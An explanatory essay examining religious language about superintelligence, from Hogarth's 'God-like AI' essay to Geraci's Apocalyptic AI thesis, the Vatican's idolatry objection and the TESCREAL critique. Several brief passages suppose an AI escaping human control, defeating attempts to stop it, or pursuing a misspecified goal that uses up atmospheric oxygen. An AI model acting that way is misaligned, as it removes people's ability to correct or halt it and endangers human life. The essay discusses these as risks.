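# "God-like AI": religious language about superintelligence and what its critics say

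## Who calls superintelligence "God-like", and what do they mean?

"God-like AI" is a name for a hypothetical computer far more capable than any human being. The investor Ian Hogarth popularized the phrase in an essay of April 2023, but people who build and fund AI, one of whom founded a church, had been describing such machines in religious terms for years before that and still do. Some use this language in praise and others in alarm.

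*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is an AI system able to do any intellectual task a human can, though definitions vary. *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, *The Atlantic*'s 2023 profile of the head of OpenAI, sets the bar at roughly the abilities of a typical college graduate, while Hogarth requires a system that can do everything humans do and also produce new scientific knowledge. *Superintelligence* is an AI system far better than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

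### Hogarth's essay

Ian Hogarth's *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* appeared in the *Financial Times* five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It begins with a dinner that February at an AI researcher's home in London. Hogarth asked a guest who had made important contributions to the field how far away AGI was. "It's possible from now onwards," the guest replied. Hogarth knew that other estimates ranged from a decade to half a century or more. He asked whether the man shouldn't be warning people. The guest seemed to Hogarth to feel the responsibility but to be carried along by the pace of the work. Back home, thinking of his four-year-old, Hogarth went from shock to anger that a few private companies were making decisions that could affect every life on Earth without the public having any say.

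Hogarth then explains that he calls AGI "God-like AI" because "a three-letter acronym doesn't capture the enormity of what AGI would represent." He describes a superintelligent computer that learns and develops autonomously, understands its environment without supervision, and can transform the world around it. "God-like" refers to the scale of these abilities, none of which is supernatural. He adds that no such system existed yet, that nobody could say when one would, and that it might escape human control and leave the human race obsolete or dead.

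Calling AGI "God-like" hides the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. By Hogarth's own definition, AGI matches human beings, whereas the computer with the three abilities is superintelligent. He later acknowledges the difference when he remarks that much of the debate depends on whether AGI will be God-like or merely "human level", but by then he has used the stronger name for most of the essay. A reader who thought human-level AI was close, but doubted that it would soon go much further, could accept the forecast from the dinner table and reject the name.

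Most of the essay argues that companies were racing to build this machine with no oversight and no idea how to do it safely. Hogarth's figures run only to spring 2023. The computing power used to train the largest models had grown a hundred-million-fold in ten years. In 2012 there was one AGI start-up, DeepMind in London, with $23 million in funding; by 2023 at least eight organisations were raising a combined $20 billion. In 2021, he and his co-author had counted fewer than 100 people at the leading labs working on alignment, the effort to give AI systems goals that match human values. That was about 2% of DeepMind's staff and 7% of OpenAI's.

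Hogarth, who knew many of the people racing to build God-like AI, says they have three motives. They sincerely believe that success would be hugely good for humanity, they have persuaded themselves that everyone will be better off if their own organisation is in control, and they want a place in history.

Hogarth bases his proposals on biology, where governments put strict international controls on "gain-of-function" research, which gives viruses new abilities, and regulate new medicines more lightly, through clinical trials. He wants the same split for AI, with lighter rules for narrow, useful systems and strict controls on anything God-like. In a thought experiment he calls the Island, experts may try to build God-like AI only inside one highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks. All other attempts are illegal, and no system can leave the Island for sale until its makers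 can prove it safe. He cites CERN, the intergovernmental particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as a working precedent for research without a profit motive. In the meantime, he asks legislators to question the heads of AI labs under oath about their timelines, their security problems and their evidence that they understand what they are building. He also urges the labs to coordinate or even merge.

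Hogarth discloses that he had backed more than 50 AI start-ups since 2014 and held a small stake in Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. His proposals would keep his companies' future product off the market, and he asks for Anthropic to go into the CERN-like body along with the rest, which counts against reading "God-like" as an investor's advertising. He also says he will stop investing in companies that speed up the race, though he plans to keep funding safety work and narrow AI.

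In June 2023, two months after the essay appeared, the British government made Hogarth chair of its new Foundation Model Taskforce, set up to study the risks of the most advanced models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, and in 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Its outside experts examine the companies' models, which is a small part of what Hogarth had asked for. He did not get his Island, because the institute has no power to forbid anyone to build anything.

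### Four uses of the language

People who talk about AI in religious words are mostly using a shorthand for great power, making a promise, giving a warning, or proposing actual worship. Their words alone don't show which. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and helped to found OpenAI, has provided examples of all four.

Some people use "God-like" as shorthand for great power. The plainest example is a remark that Hogarth quotes from Ke Jie, the Go champion who lost to a DeepMind program in 2017. Ke said the program had still played rather like a human the year before but had since become "like a god of Go". He meant only that it was unbeatable at the game.

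The phrase "digital god" began in much the same way. In April 2023 Musk told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson about late-night talks at the house of Larry Page, the co-founder of Google. Musk said Page had wanted digital superintelligence, "basically a digital god, if you will, as soon as possible", as quoted by Futurism. The Christian Post's *Elon Musk says Google co-founder wanted to build AI 'digital god'* correctly attributes the hope for superintelligence to Page and the description of it as a god to Musk. The talks were private, and this account comes from Musk, who had fallen out with Page and helped to start a competitor to Google.

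Retellings have made even this account less clear. Fortune (2023) inserted the word "become" into Musk's sentence, which makes it sound as if somebody hoped to turn into a god. The Irish Times (2025) reports that Musk compared the unchecked acceleration of AI to the creation of a "digital God", and leaves Page out of the story.

Musk discussed the quarrel again on 1 December 2026, in the first episode of *God Coded*, a podcast from *Tablet* magazine. The Chinese business site Huxiu published a translation, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). In it, Musk says he was worried about safety, not the idea of a digital god. By his account, he and Page fell out at his birthday party in the Napa Valley, when he insisted that humans must still exist alongside machine minds in the future and Page called him a "speciesist" for taking the human side. If his account is right, the two would have quarrelled just as bitterly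 over "superintelligence" as over a "digital god".

**Promise.** In November 2023, Altman told the *Financial Times* that ChatGPT and OpenAI's other offerings were only channels into "one single product, which is intelligence, magic intelligence in the sky". In context, this is closer to a sales pitch than a religious statement, though it does evoke a higher power and journalists often list it among the industry's religious sayings. The Decoder's *OpenAI's big goal is "magic intelligence in the sky"* reports that Altman was talking about AGI and hoping for more money from Microsoft, which had already invested $10 billion that year.

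Musk's language is more openly biblical. *Is AI Humanity's Path to Godhood?* (Alex McFarland, 2026), a column written from a Christian standpoint, discusses his talk of AI as a way to "Jesus-level" miracles. Such promises predate the current AI boom. A sociologist writing for The Immanent Frame's *the future of the religious past* (2026) spent four months in Silicon Valley in 2001 and interviewed about 40 people working on AI, virtual reality and related fields. Their confidence that technology could solve every problem, including existential ones, had taken the form of a hope for salvation.

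Hogarth has some sympathy for that hope. His younger sister Rosemary, a doctor, died of a brain tumour in 2015 while the family waited for a treatment that never arrived. He calls the optimists "evangelists" and writes, "I understand why people want to believe," but he still thinks the risks are too high.

Some people use religious language about AI as a warning. Musk told a conference in 2014 that "we are summoning the demon", a line revisited in Keumars Afifi-Sabet's *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'* (2026). Hogarth's own phrase is also a warning. The best-known recent example comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. He told the Associated Press "It really is godlike", as Krysta Fauria reports in *AI apocalypse?* (2025). Hinton told Fauria that he wanted to wake people up so that they would press politicians to act, though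 the quote could pass for admiration on its own. He had left Google in 2023 and begun to speak in public about the dangers, partly because he felt "somewhat responsible".

Other warnings are aimed at the builders. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who helped to organise a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, spoke to Fauria of "the pseudoreligious pursuit to try to build an alternative God". Hogarth quotes the computer scientist Timnit Gebru telling developers not to try to build a God at all. Even Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said that people in the industry talk "almost as if they think they're creating God or something", though he was promoting his own AI venture at the time. These speakers use religious language to criticise what they think other people believe, and Tegmark, at least, also holds that the machine would be dangerous.

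Anthony Levandowski, an engineer known for his work on self-driving cars, used the word "God" literally. In 2015 he founded a religious corporation in California called Way of the Future. According to records that *Wired* magazine obtained and The Aquila Report quotes, its purpose was "to develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence", and to improve society through worship of that Godhead. When the news came out, the church had no worshippers, building, scripture or rituals. It is therefore evidence of what one wealthy engineer was willing to state in a legal document, but very weak evidence that anyone worships AI.

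In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, published in The MIT Press Reader, Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, counts Way of the Future as a literal case of religious belief. He anticipates the objection that many people imagine a godlike AI tongue in cheek and do not confuse it with the God of the Bible. The objection surely holds for the sayings of Ke and Altman, but it is weaker for Way of the Future, whose founder filed papers to incorporate it.

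Musk now expects worship on a larger scale. IBTimes UK's *'To Optimus, We Are the Gods'* (2026) reported his suggestion, in a preview of the *God Coded* episode, that people may come to worship AI. In Huxiu's translation of the full conversation, he says more firmly that people will idolise AI if they don't already. He reasons that a mind far beyond the human one would look divine to many people, and that some of them would worship it. He also tells what he calls an old joke among AI people, in which scientists keep building cleverer machines and asking each one whether God exists, until a superintelligence answers that now he does.

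That is almost the plot of "Answer", a 1954 short story by Fredric Brown, which the University of Chicago Divinity School lists among the forerunners of Levandowski's church. Musk is predicting how people will behave, and the only evidence he offers is the size of the gap in intelligence. He does not recommend the practice or suggest that the machine would deserve it.

### How much of God is in "God-like"?

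Jewish, Christian and Muslim philosophers have traditionally described God as all-knowing, all-powerful, perfectly good and uncreated. A superintelligence, as its proponents and critics imagine it, would be something like all-knowing and all-powerful. It might or might not be perfectly good, and it would necessarily be created.

The God of the philosophers knows every truth and never had to learn any of them. Hogarth's machine learns, so there are things it does not yet know. A superintelligence has to be far better than the best humans, but it does not have to be omniscient, and it could surpass them by a huge margin while remaining ignorant of a great deal. Some of its limits would be permanent. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer program can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever, and this limit would also apply to a superintelligent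 computer.

On the traditional view, God can do anything logically possible simply by willing it. A superintelligence would need electricity, chips and some way of acting on the world, whether through machines or through people it had persuaded. Hogarth assumes such limits when he proposes that governments control access to advanced hardware and that God-like AI be built behind secure walls, since walls could not contain an omnipotent being. McFarland, writing from a religious perspective, says that technological triumphs "do not confer omnipotence nor personal salvation". The warnings can still hold without omnipotence, because a machine would only need enough power to defeat every human attempt to stop it.

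An important difference between God and a superintelligence is goodness. God is traditionally perfectly good as well as all-powerful, which is why believers can take comfort in God's power. The definition of superintelligence doesn't specify what goals the machine would have. Hogarth borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which the United Nations asks an AGI to make the oceans less acidic and specifies that the by-products must be non-toxic and must not harm fish. The system finds a catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The system has no malice, but it is very capable and has the wrong goal. Alignment research exists because goodness has to be built into such a system, and Hogarth calls alignment an essentially unsolved problem.

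People who promise great things from superintelligence and people who warn about it can agree about its power and still expect opposite outcomes. Those who make the promises assume the machine will be benevolent, often without saying so. Musk makes the assumption explicit in the December interview, where he picks as his favourite future the one in Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, in which superintelligent AIs look after human beings and help them to flourish. The people who give the warnings assume that nobody knows how to build such a machine.

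*Being uncreated.* In the traditional account God has no maker, whereas a superintelligence would have many. Hogarth's talk of "infinite self-improvement" comes closest to describing a machine that is the source of itself, but someone would still have to build the first version. Ian M. Giatti, in *Were humans created in God's image?*, reports Musk saying in the same interview that you could call whatever entity created the universe God. By that definition, nothing that humans build could be God. Musk gives the divine role to humans when he discusses Optimus, the humanoid robot that Tesla is making in the human image, saying that "to Optimus, we are the gods."

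"God-like" fits what Hogarth fears better with a small g, because what he describes is close to the gods of Greek myth. They had parents. They were immensely strong and knew a great deal, but other gods and sometimes mortals could trick them, and they helped or ruined human beings as it suited them. Hogarth's capital G suggests a God whose goodness believers can count on.

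## Is the hope for superintelligence a religious idea?

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Knox College in Illinois, argues that the hope for superintelligent machines took its shape from ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In *Apocalyptic AI and the Stories Technology Tells with Robert Geraci*, a 2026 podcast interview from Hunger for Wholeness, he recalls planning a dissertation on religion, science and art, and picking robotics as the science because "everybody likes robots". He then read roboticists' books for the public and found them full of immortality and the resurrection of the dead.

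Geraci calls this body of ideas "Apocalyptic AI". He uses *apocalyptic* as scholars of religion do, for the belief that a corrupt world will soon give way to a perfect one, so the term describes a hope rather than a catastrophe, as it would in everyday speech. This belief is common in apocalypses, which are texts that report a divine revelation. Adherents of Apocalyptic AI expect intelligent machines and *mind uploading*, the hypothetical copying of a person's mind into a computer, to bring about a perfect world without death.

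### The apocalyptic pattern

Geraci's ancient sources are Paul's letters, the Book of Revelation and three Jewish works that most Bibles leave out: 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch. The last two were written in the decades after Rome destroyed the Jerusalem Temple in 70 CE, by people who wanted to know why God allowed the wicked to prosper. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) sums up the answer these texts share. God will soon defeat the forces of evil and set up a new kingdom. Human beings are too tainted by sin to live there as they are, so they will receive glorified, angelic bodies in which to live there for ever. God has already decided that all of this will happen.

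His modern sources are popular science books. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who later worked at Google, brought Moravec's ideas to a much larger audience in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The *Singularity* is the moment when machine intelligence rapidly overtakes human intelligence.

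In the journal article *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) found that three features of the ancient texts reappear in these books: alienation from the world, desire for a new, heavenly world, and purified bodies to live in there. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) added a fourth feature, a divided world, and listed it first.

| Element | Ancient apocalyptic texts | Moravec and Kurzweil |
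|---|---|---|
| A divided world | Good against evil | Mind against body, machine against biology |
| Alienation | Good people suffer while evil has power | Brains learn slowly, forget quickly and die. Moravec thought the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst thing about death |
| A perfect world, coming soon | God's kingdom, free of all evil | Machine minds spread across the cosmos: Moravec's "Mind Fire", Kurzweil's universe "waking up" |
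| New bodies | Glorified, angelic bodies | Minds uploaded into robots, and later into virtual bodies |

Kurzweil relies on what he calls the Law of Accelerating Returns in the way the ancient writers relied on God's plan. According to this law, orderly systems such as human culture must grow exponentially. He treats Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, as one case of it. Both men also expect to raise the dead. They hold that a person is a pattern in the brain, so a sufficiently exact simulation of a dead person would be as good as the original. Their timetable also resembles a Christian one. Some Christians expect Jesus to reign on Earth for a thousand years before God destroys the Earth and creates the New Jerusalem, and Geraci's futurists expect technology to provide an earthly paradise before machines replace biological life.

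The new bodies are the weakest match. Paul expected the dead to rise with bodies, though transformed ones. Moravec and Kurzweil think the body holds the mind back, and they see a robot body as only a stage on the way to having no body. Kurzweil writes that in cyberspace "a virtual body will do just fine". The theologian Noreen Herzfeld pointed out in 2002 that such hopes were at odds with most of what Christianity promises. The futurists also differ among themselves, since Kevin Warwick, a British engineer on Geraci's list, expects people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains.

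### Borrowing or coincidence?

Geraci claims that the futurists absorbed the pattern of their hopes from an American culture steeped in Christianity, and kept it after they had given up the religion. This is a stronger claim than that their hopes resemble Christian ones, since people who fear death might dream of escaping it without ever having heard of the Book of Revelation.

Geraci has some direct evidence. Kurzweil called his work a "spiritual quest", wrote about the need for a new religion and spoke to Unitarian Universalists, whose religious movement has no fixed creed. Moravec was not a Christian, but *Robot* is full of biblical allusions, and Geraci thinks he chose them deliberately. Geraci relied on Moravec's books because Moravec declined to meet him, saying he was too busy making it happen to talk about it.

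In *Religion among Robots*, Geraci (2024) discusses with some sympathy a theory that makes borrowing from religion less necessary to explain the hope for superintelligence. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Sims Bainbridge proposed that people trade with each other for whatever they lack, and that they invented gods to trade with because no human can supply immortality. If that is right, people who stop trusting the gods will look for immortality elsewhere, and science is an obvious candidate. Geraci warns that the theory may be "wildly inaccurate", though he thinks it fits the present very well. If everyone wants immortality anyway, the wish need not come from an ancient source, and borrowing is needed to explain only the more peculiar features of the hope, such as the certainty, the short wait and the two-stage timetable. I would be surprised if general human longing produced all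 of those, and they are the stronger part of Geraci's case.

Geraci also writes about Bainbridge, a programme director at the US National Science Foundation who helped found the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group dedicated to making mind uploading possible. Bainbridge expected technology to deliver what the gods had only promised, and so to drive out religion.

Geraci uses Japan as a comparison. In Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, *kami*, or sacred power, is present in trees, rocks and manufactured things, so a robot can be sacred even if it doesn't help anyone leave this world. In 1928 Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton for the celebrations of Emperor Hirohito's accession, and some people prayed to it. When factories installed their early industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rites and workers brought flowers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the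 buddha-nature, the potential for buddhahood, but he meant that everything has it. He also denied that anyone could be sure a robot would ever be conscious.

The contrast supports, but can't prove, the idea that a society's religion affects what its people hope for from machines. Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, and Geraci himself wrote in 2010 that the comparison needed considerably more data. Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, is wary of such contrasts. In *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, she complains to Brickell that people contrast a rational West with "animism" elsewhere in very broad strokes and overlook the West's own animism. Geraci doesn't think the West is free of religion, but his sketch of Japan is broad. Syed Mustafa Ali objects that Geraci's analysis leaves out the history and politics of race and colonialism. Geraci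 and Robinson introduced this objection to readers in the same journal issue, calling it a "powerful remonstrance."

### How far the ideas have spread

Geraci's book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) presents the hope of uploading as commonplace across Western culture. Some of his evidence comes from Second Life, an online world built by its users, who move through it as animated figures. He joined in 2007 and stayed for several years. Christians were building churches there, and transhumanists, who want technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, were building futuristic utopias. In AI and Faith's *Professor Robert Geraci Discusses Epic and Alternative Life in AI*, he said that such a place helps people to see "the potential for digital transcendence". That may be so, but people who spend their evenings in a virtual world are more open than most to the idea of moving into one, so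 their interest is weak evidence that the hope is common across Western culture.

Geraci's evidence from robotics is mixed. Of the robot enthusiasts who answered a survey he promoted on robots.net and elsewhere, 30% had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book. But at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed these claims before. In 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for engineers, ran a special report on the Singularity in which most contributors thought it very distant or impossible. Geraci still counts the report as a sign of influence because the editors considered the subject worth debating, a standard that almost any coverage would meet.

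Kurzweil testified to Congress in favour of a national nanotechnology programme, and Geraci credits him and other advocates with getting Congress to double its spending on the field. A 2007 report by Congress's Joint Economic Committee cited Kurzweil and discussed the Singularity. Google helped to pay for Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded at a NASA research park in California, and more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme. This shows that Kurzweil had access to powerful people. It is much weaker evidence that they shared his hope of living for ever, since a legislator could vote for nanotechnology only for the sake of better materials and medicines.

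Geraci does not say the futurists are wrong. He wrote in 2010 that their promises mattered "whether or not they are plausible", and in 2024 that he took no side on either the old or new kinds of immortal salvation. In the 2026 interview he was "on the fence" about superintelligence and more doubtful about the universal wealth that is supposed to follow. Moravec had predicted that everybody would own shares in the robot companies and live on the proceeds, but Geraci could not see why the owners would hand the shares over.

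### Warnings without a heaven

Moravec and Kurzweil promised salvation, whereas many people who talk about superintelligence today are afraid of it. Hogarth's essay is apocalyptic in the everyday sense but hardly at all in Geraci's. Hogarth expects a short wait, but his essay has little else from the table. He doesn't despise the body or hope to leave it, and he wanted a cure for his sister. His proposals would leave the world much as it is.

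Hogarth also thinks people can still prevent the disaster. In the ancient apocalypses God has fixed the outcome, and in Kurzweil's books the laws of progress determine it. Hogarth wrote his essay to change the outcome, so it is closer to the Book of Jonah, in which a prophet announces the destruction of Nineveh, the inhabitants repent and God spares the city.

The same person can both hope for superintelligence and fear it, though. Hugo de Garis, one of the writers Geraci groups under Apocalyptic AI, published a book in 2005 about a bitter future conflict over whether to build "Godlike" machines. Its subtitle used that word 18 years before Hogarth's essay. Musk warns of a demon and also looks forward to the benevolent machines of the *Culture* novels. Geraci's pattern may describe such a person's hopes but not their fears.

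Singler compared the optimism at a transhumanist event with the despair of people online who expected machines to dominate humanity, and concluded that anxiety lay behind both. Her account covers the people Geraci's leaves out, but it is less specific, because anxiety also lies behind vaccination campaigns and nuclear treaties without making them religious.

Singler and Watts (2024) observe in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* that human-level AI always seems to lie in the future, so one can also view the whole field as a *millenarian* project, like a group that awaits an imminent transformation of the world. But ordinary engineering projects also miss deadlines, and AI systems have come much closer to human level since 2024. The introduction to Farsight's *Deus in Machina*, an interview with Singler, makes a more modest claim that fits the warnings better: people use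 familiar ideas, such as destiny and the end of the world, to explain what an unfamiliar technology means. On that view, a speaker can use religious language without holding the beliefs it comes from.

### What counts as a religion?

Whether Apocalyptic AI is a religion depends largely on how religion is defined. Many people think a religion requires belief in something supernatural, such as a god or an immaterial soul. By that definition, Moravec and Kurzweil's beliefs aren't religious. Their critics think they almost certainly overestimate how easy it is to copy a person, but the two men expect to do it with computers and brain scans, and they reject the God of the Bible.

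Other scholars define religion by what it does in people's lives. Geraci takes this approach from the historian David Chidester, who describes religion as negotiating what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Chidester also writes of "authentic fakes", practices that are fraudulent as religion but serve a real religious function because they give people a community or a sense of purpose. Geraci counts the Apocalyptic AI strand of transhumanism as an authentic fake, although transhumanist groups generally call themselves philosophical or scientific. The philosopher Émile P. Torres also relies on this kind of definition in charging that such movements amount to a "secular religion".

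This definition is broad. Scholars have used the same approach to find religion in professional sport and the marketing of Coca-Cola, and Geraci has admitted that a scholar of religion may be like the man with a hammer to whom everything looks like a nail. Applying the definition also requires evidence about people's lives, which books alone can't supply. The Order of Cosmic Engineers may well have given its members a purpose and a community, but the roboticists at Carnegie Mellon who had never talked about uploading can't have been getting either from the idea.

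Geraci sometimes uses a different test, based on what a belief promises. In 2024 he called the idea that humans will become immortal and godlike "transparently religious", whether people credit God or the laws of nature. By this test, we can classify Kurzweil's beliefs as religious without studying his followers. The test does not cover a researcher who expects superintelligence to cure diseases or prove theorems and has no interest in living forever. So the hope for superintelligence is not in itself a religious idea, even if the hope of salvation through it is.

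Way of the Future, Anthony Levandowski's AI church, comes closest to meeting every definition. He closed it in February 2021 and gave its remaining funds, more than $172,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation. According to The MIT Press Reader, he announced in November 2023 that he was restarting it with, by his own count, a "couple thousand people". He spoke of things that can "see everything, be everywhere, know everything" and perhaps guide people as God would.

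### The idolatry objection

Religious believers have their own complaint, that the hope for superintelligence is idolatry, the sin of treating something people have made as if it were God. The complaint is very old and appears in the Book of Exodus, where the Israelites make a golden calf and worship it.

*Antiqua et nova* (2025), a Vatican note on AI that Pope Francis approved, warns that AI may be more seductive than older idols. The Psalms mock idols for having mouths that cannot speak, whereas AI can speak, or at least appears to. But people design AI, train it on material that other people produced and keep it running by their labour. The note concludes that anyone who turns to AI as a greater being is worshipping humanity, which "becomes enslaved to its own work". It also rejects the transhumanists' low opinion of the body, because it holds that a person is body and soul inseparably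 united. Pope Leo XIV, Francis's successor, also discussed AI in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* in May 2026.

Parts of the Vatican's case depend on what AI can do. The Vatican calls AI "a pale reflection of humanity", a description that would not seem to fit a superintelligence. Its main objection, that worshipping AI is idolatry, would still apply, because greater intelligence is no reason for worship. An atheist can't accept the charge of idolatry as it stands, but can share the practical worry behind it, that people will defer to a machine and forget that a company built it and makes money from it.

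James McGrath, a New Testament scholar who blogs as religionprof, raises the same worry in *Religion And Rogue AI* (2026). His big concern is that humans will treat "the work of their hands as divine", which he contrasts with the fear that AI will become sentient and rebel. The two dangers are compatible, and people who revered a machine would probably be slower to notice that it was out of control, or to switch it off.

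Some American pastors attribute the ambition to be God to AI itself. In *AI Has a God Problem*, a *Wall Street Journal* article, Higgins (2026) describes a sermon by Joseph Hutchinson, the 74-year-old pastor of a Baptist church in Orangeburg, South Carolina. Hutchinson began with the Book of Revelation, explained how AI fits into the end times and warned his listeners that "AI wants to be God". The Vatican, by contrast, specifies in its note that it uses human terms for AI only figuratively. Hutchinson told Higgins that in roughly 50 years of preaching he had never heard as much anxiety about anything, including wars and the economy. He has also noticed that as people hear more predictions of doom, more of them decide that the preacher and the Bible must have been right. His congregation of about 150 doesn't represent American Christianity, but Higgins reports that opposition from churches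 is becoming a political risk for the AI companies.

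## What does the TESCREAL critique claim, and how well does it stand up?

Geraci took no side on whether machines could save anybody, but Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres think the hope for superintelligence belongs to a dangerous ideology with roots in eugenics. They argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which the online journal *First Monday* published in April 2024, that this ideology explains why companies are trying to build AGI at all.

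Google fired Gebru in December 2020 after she refused to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models, according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Utopia for Whom?’* (2023). She then founded the research institute DAIR. Torres spent about ten years inside the movement they now attack. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres describes leaving the evangelical Christianity of their childhood and finding that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". They now call themself an "ardent apostate". Torres has first-hand knowledge of the movement, but people who have left a faith seldom give the most neutral accounts of it.

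The acronym began as a way to save space. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation from 2023, Torres gives the example of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Whenever Bostrom came up, the two writers had to explain that he was a transhumanist, had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected the Singularity, worked closely with effective altruists and had helped found longtermism, so they shortened the list of ideologies to initials. The dates below come mostly from Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a sympathetic summary of the paper.

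| Ideology | Central idea | Beginnings |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind | Julian Huxley, a biologist, popularised the word in 1957 |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan should grow without limit, with help from free markets | Extropy Institute, 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon far surpass people, who should help to bring this about | The word dates from 1991 |
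| Cosmism | People should merge with machines, spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel's manifesto, 2010, after a Russian movement of the 19th century |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | Eliezer Yudkowsky's web forum LessWrong, 2009 |
| Effective Altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good they can | Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
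| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics | The word dates from 2017 |

Gebru and Torres claim that the seven TESCREAL ideologies form one connected movement, that this movement descends from Anglo-American eugenics and drives the race to AGI, and that nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, journalists' investigations of money and personal ties, and histories of eugenics. These are a historian's methods, and they suit every claim except the one about testing, which is a matter of engineering.

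The paper appeared in a special issue on power in AI. The issue's editors told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that they had sought work that was struggling to get published, and that the contributors reviewed one another's papers. Much of the hostile scrutiny has therefore come after publication.

### One movement?

The main evidence for a single movement is that the same people were involved in several of the ideologies. Yudkowsky was an Extropian, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with more than $1.6 million from the investor Peter Thiel, and started LessWrong in 2009. Bostrom's institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. These connections are well documented, at least for the leading figures.

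In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community, accepts part of the claim. Brennan argues by analogy that a medieval peasant looking at American politics would notice that Republicans and Democrats, who seem to disagree about everything, both believe in elections and free speech. Similarly, Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan thinks the label helps outsiders see these assumptions.

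Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the ideas as accepting them all. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle space. Gebru conceded something similar at the Truthdig event, saying that the "REAL" part of the acronym did not have to be transhumanist, although longtermists seemed to be. She thought all seven shared a habit of maximising some measure of value. But Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle, and if Rationalism and Effective Altruism can belong without it, the movement is a loose one.

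Andreessen is the hardest case. Torres (2023) points out in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that his Twitter profile included the word "TESCREAList" for a while. But Brennan told Religion News Service that it was dishonest to lump him in with the rationalists. According to Brennan, Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates expect it either to kill everyone or to make people immortal. Torres replies that family disputes can be vicious, and Brennan partly agrees, saying that Lutherans most hate "a different kind of Lutheran".

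The TESCREAL label covers both people who want to ban superintelligence and people who want to speed up its development. Related movements can disagree, but when they disagree this much, readers can infer very little from the label about what any one person will do. The label is useful for showing who is connected to whom, but it is an unreliable guide to what those people believe.

### Descent from eugenics

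Eugenics was the project of improving the human stock by controlling who had children. Francis Galton, the English scientist who coined the word in 1883, hoped to breed a gifted race through well-chosen marriages. Others used force. From 1909 until 1979, California sterilised people it considered unfit. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics. The second wave followed advances in genetic engineering. Its enthusiasts hoped to improve people within a single generation and presented enhancement as a personal choice.

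Huxley connects the two waves. He wrote in 1957 that the human species could "transcend itself", and two years later he became president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru said at the Truthdig event that she had expected a roundabout connection and was surprised to find "a direct link". She is right about transhumanism. The other ideologies are linked to eugenics through transhumanism, so the link is weakest for the rationalists and effective altruists who have no interest in transcending the species.

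Gebru and Torres also argue that the prejudices of the first wave are still widespread in the movement. Leading figures on the Extropian mailing list ranked races by intelligence in messages from 1996. Several prominent longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scoring system that deducted points from candidates with an IQ of 100 and awarded points only for IQs above 120.

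This evidence concerns recent people and institutions, so it would matter even without Huxley's writings. But it doesn't show how common the attitudes are. Torres said that their first article for Truthdig catalogued "some of the more egregious and shocking instances", which can't establish that a view is widespread. That would take a survey, preferably one that also covered universities and technology companies outside the movement.

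Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion at the University of Wisconsin, objects to the argument from ancestry. In The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age*, published in August 2026, she writes that early twentieth-century eugenics was a normal application of science, not a perversion of it, so its traces are too widespread for a connection with it to set anyone apart. Statistics, for example, developed alongside it. Rejecting transhumanism because of Huxley would be like rejecting a drug trial because Galton pioneered the study of correlation. Both would commit the *genetic fallacy* of judging a claim by its origin instead of the evidence for it.

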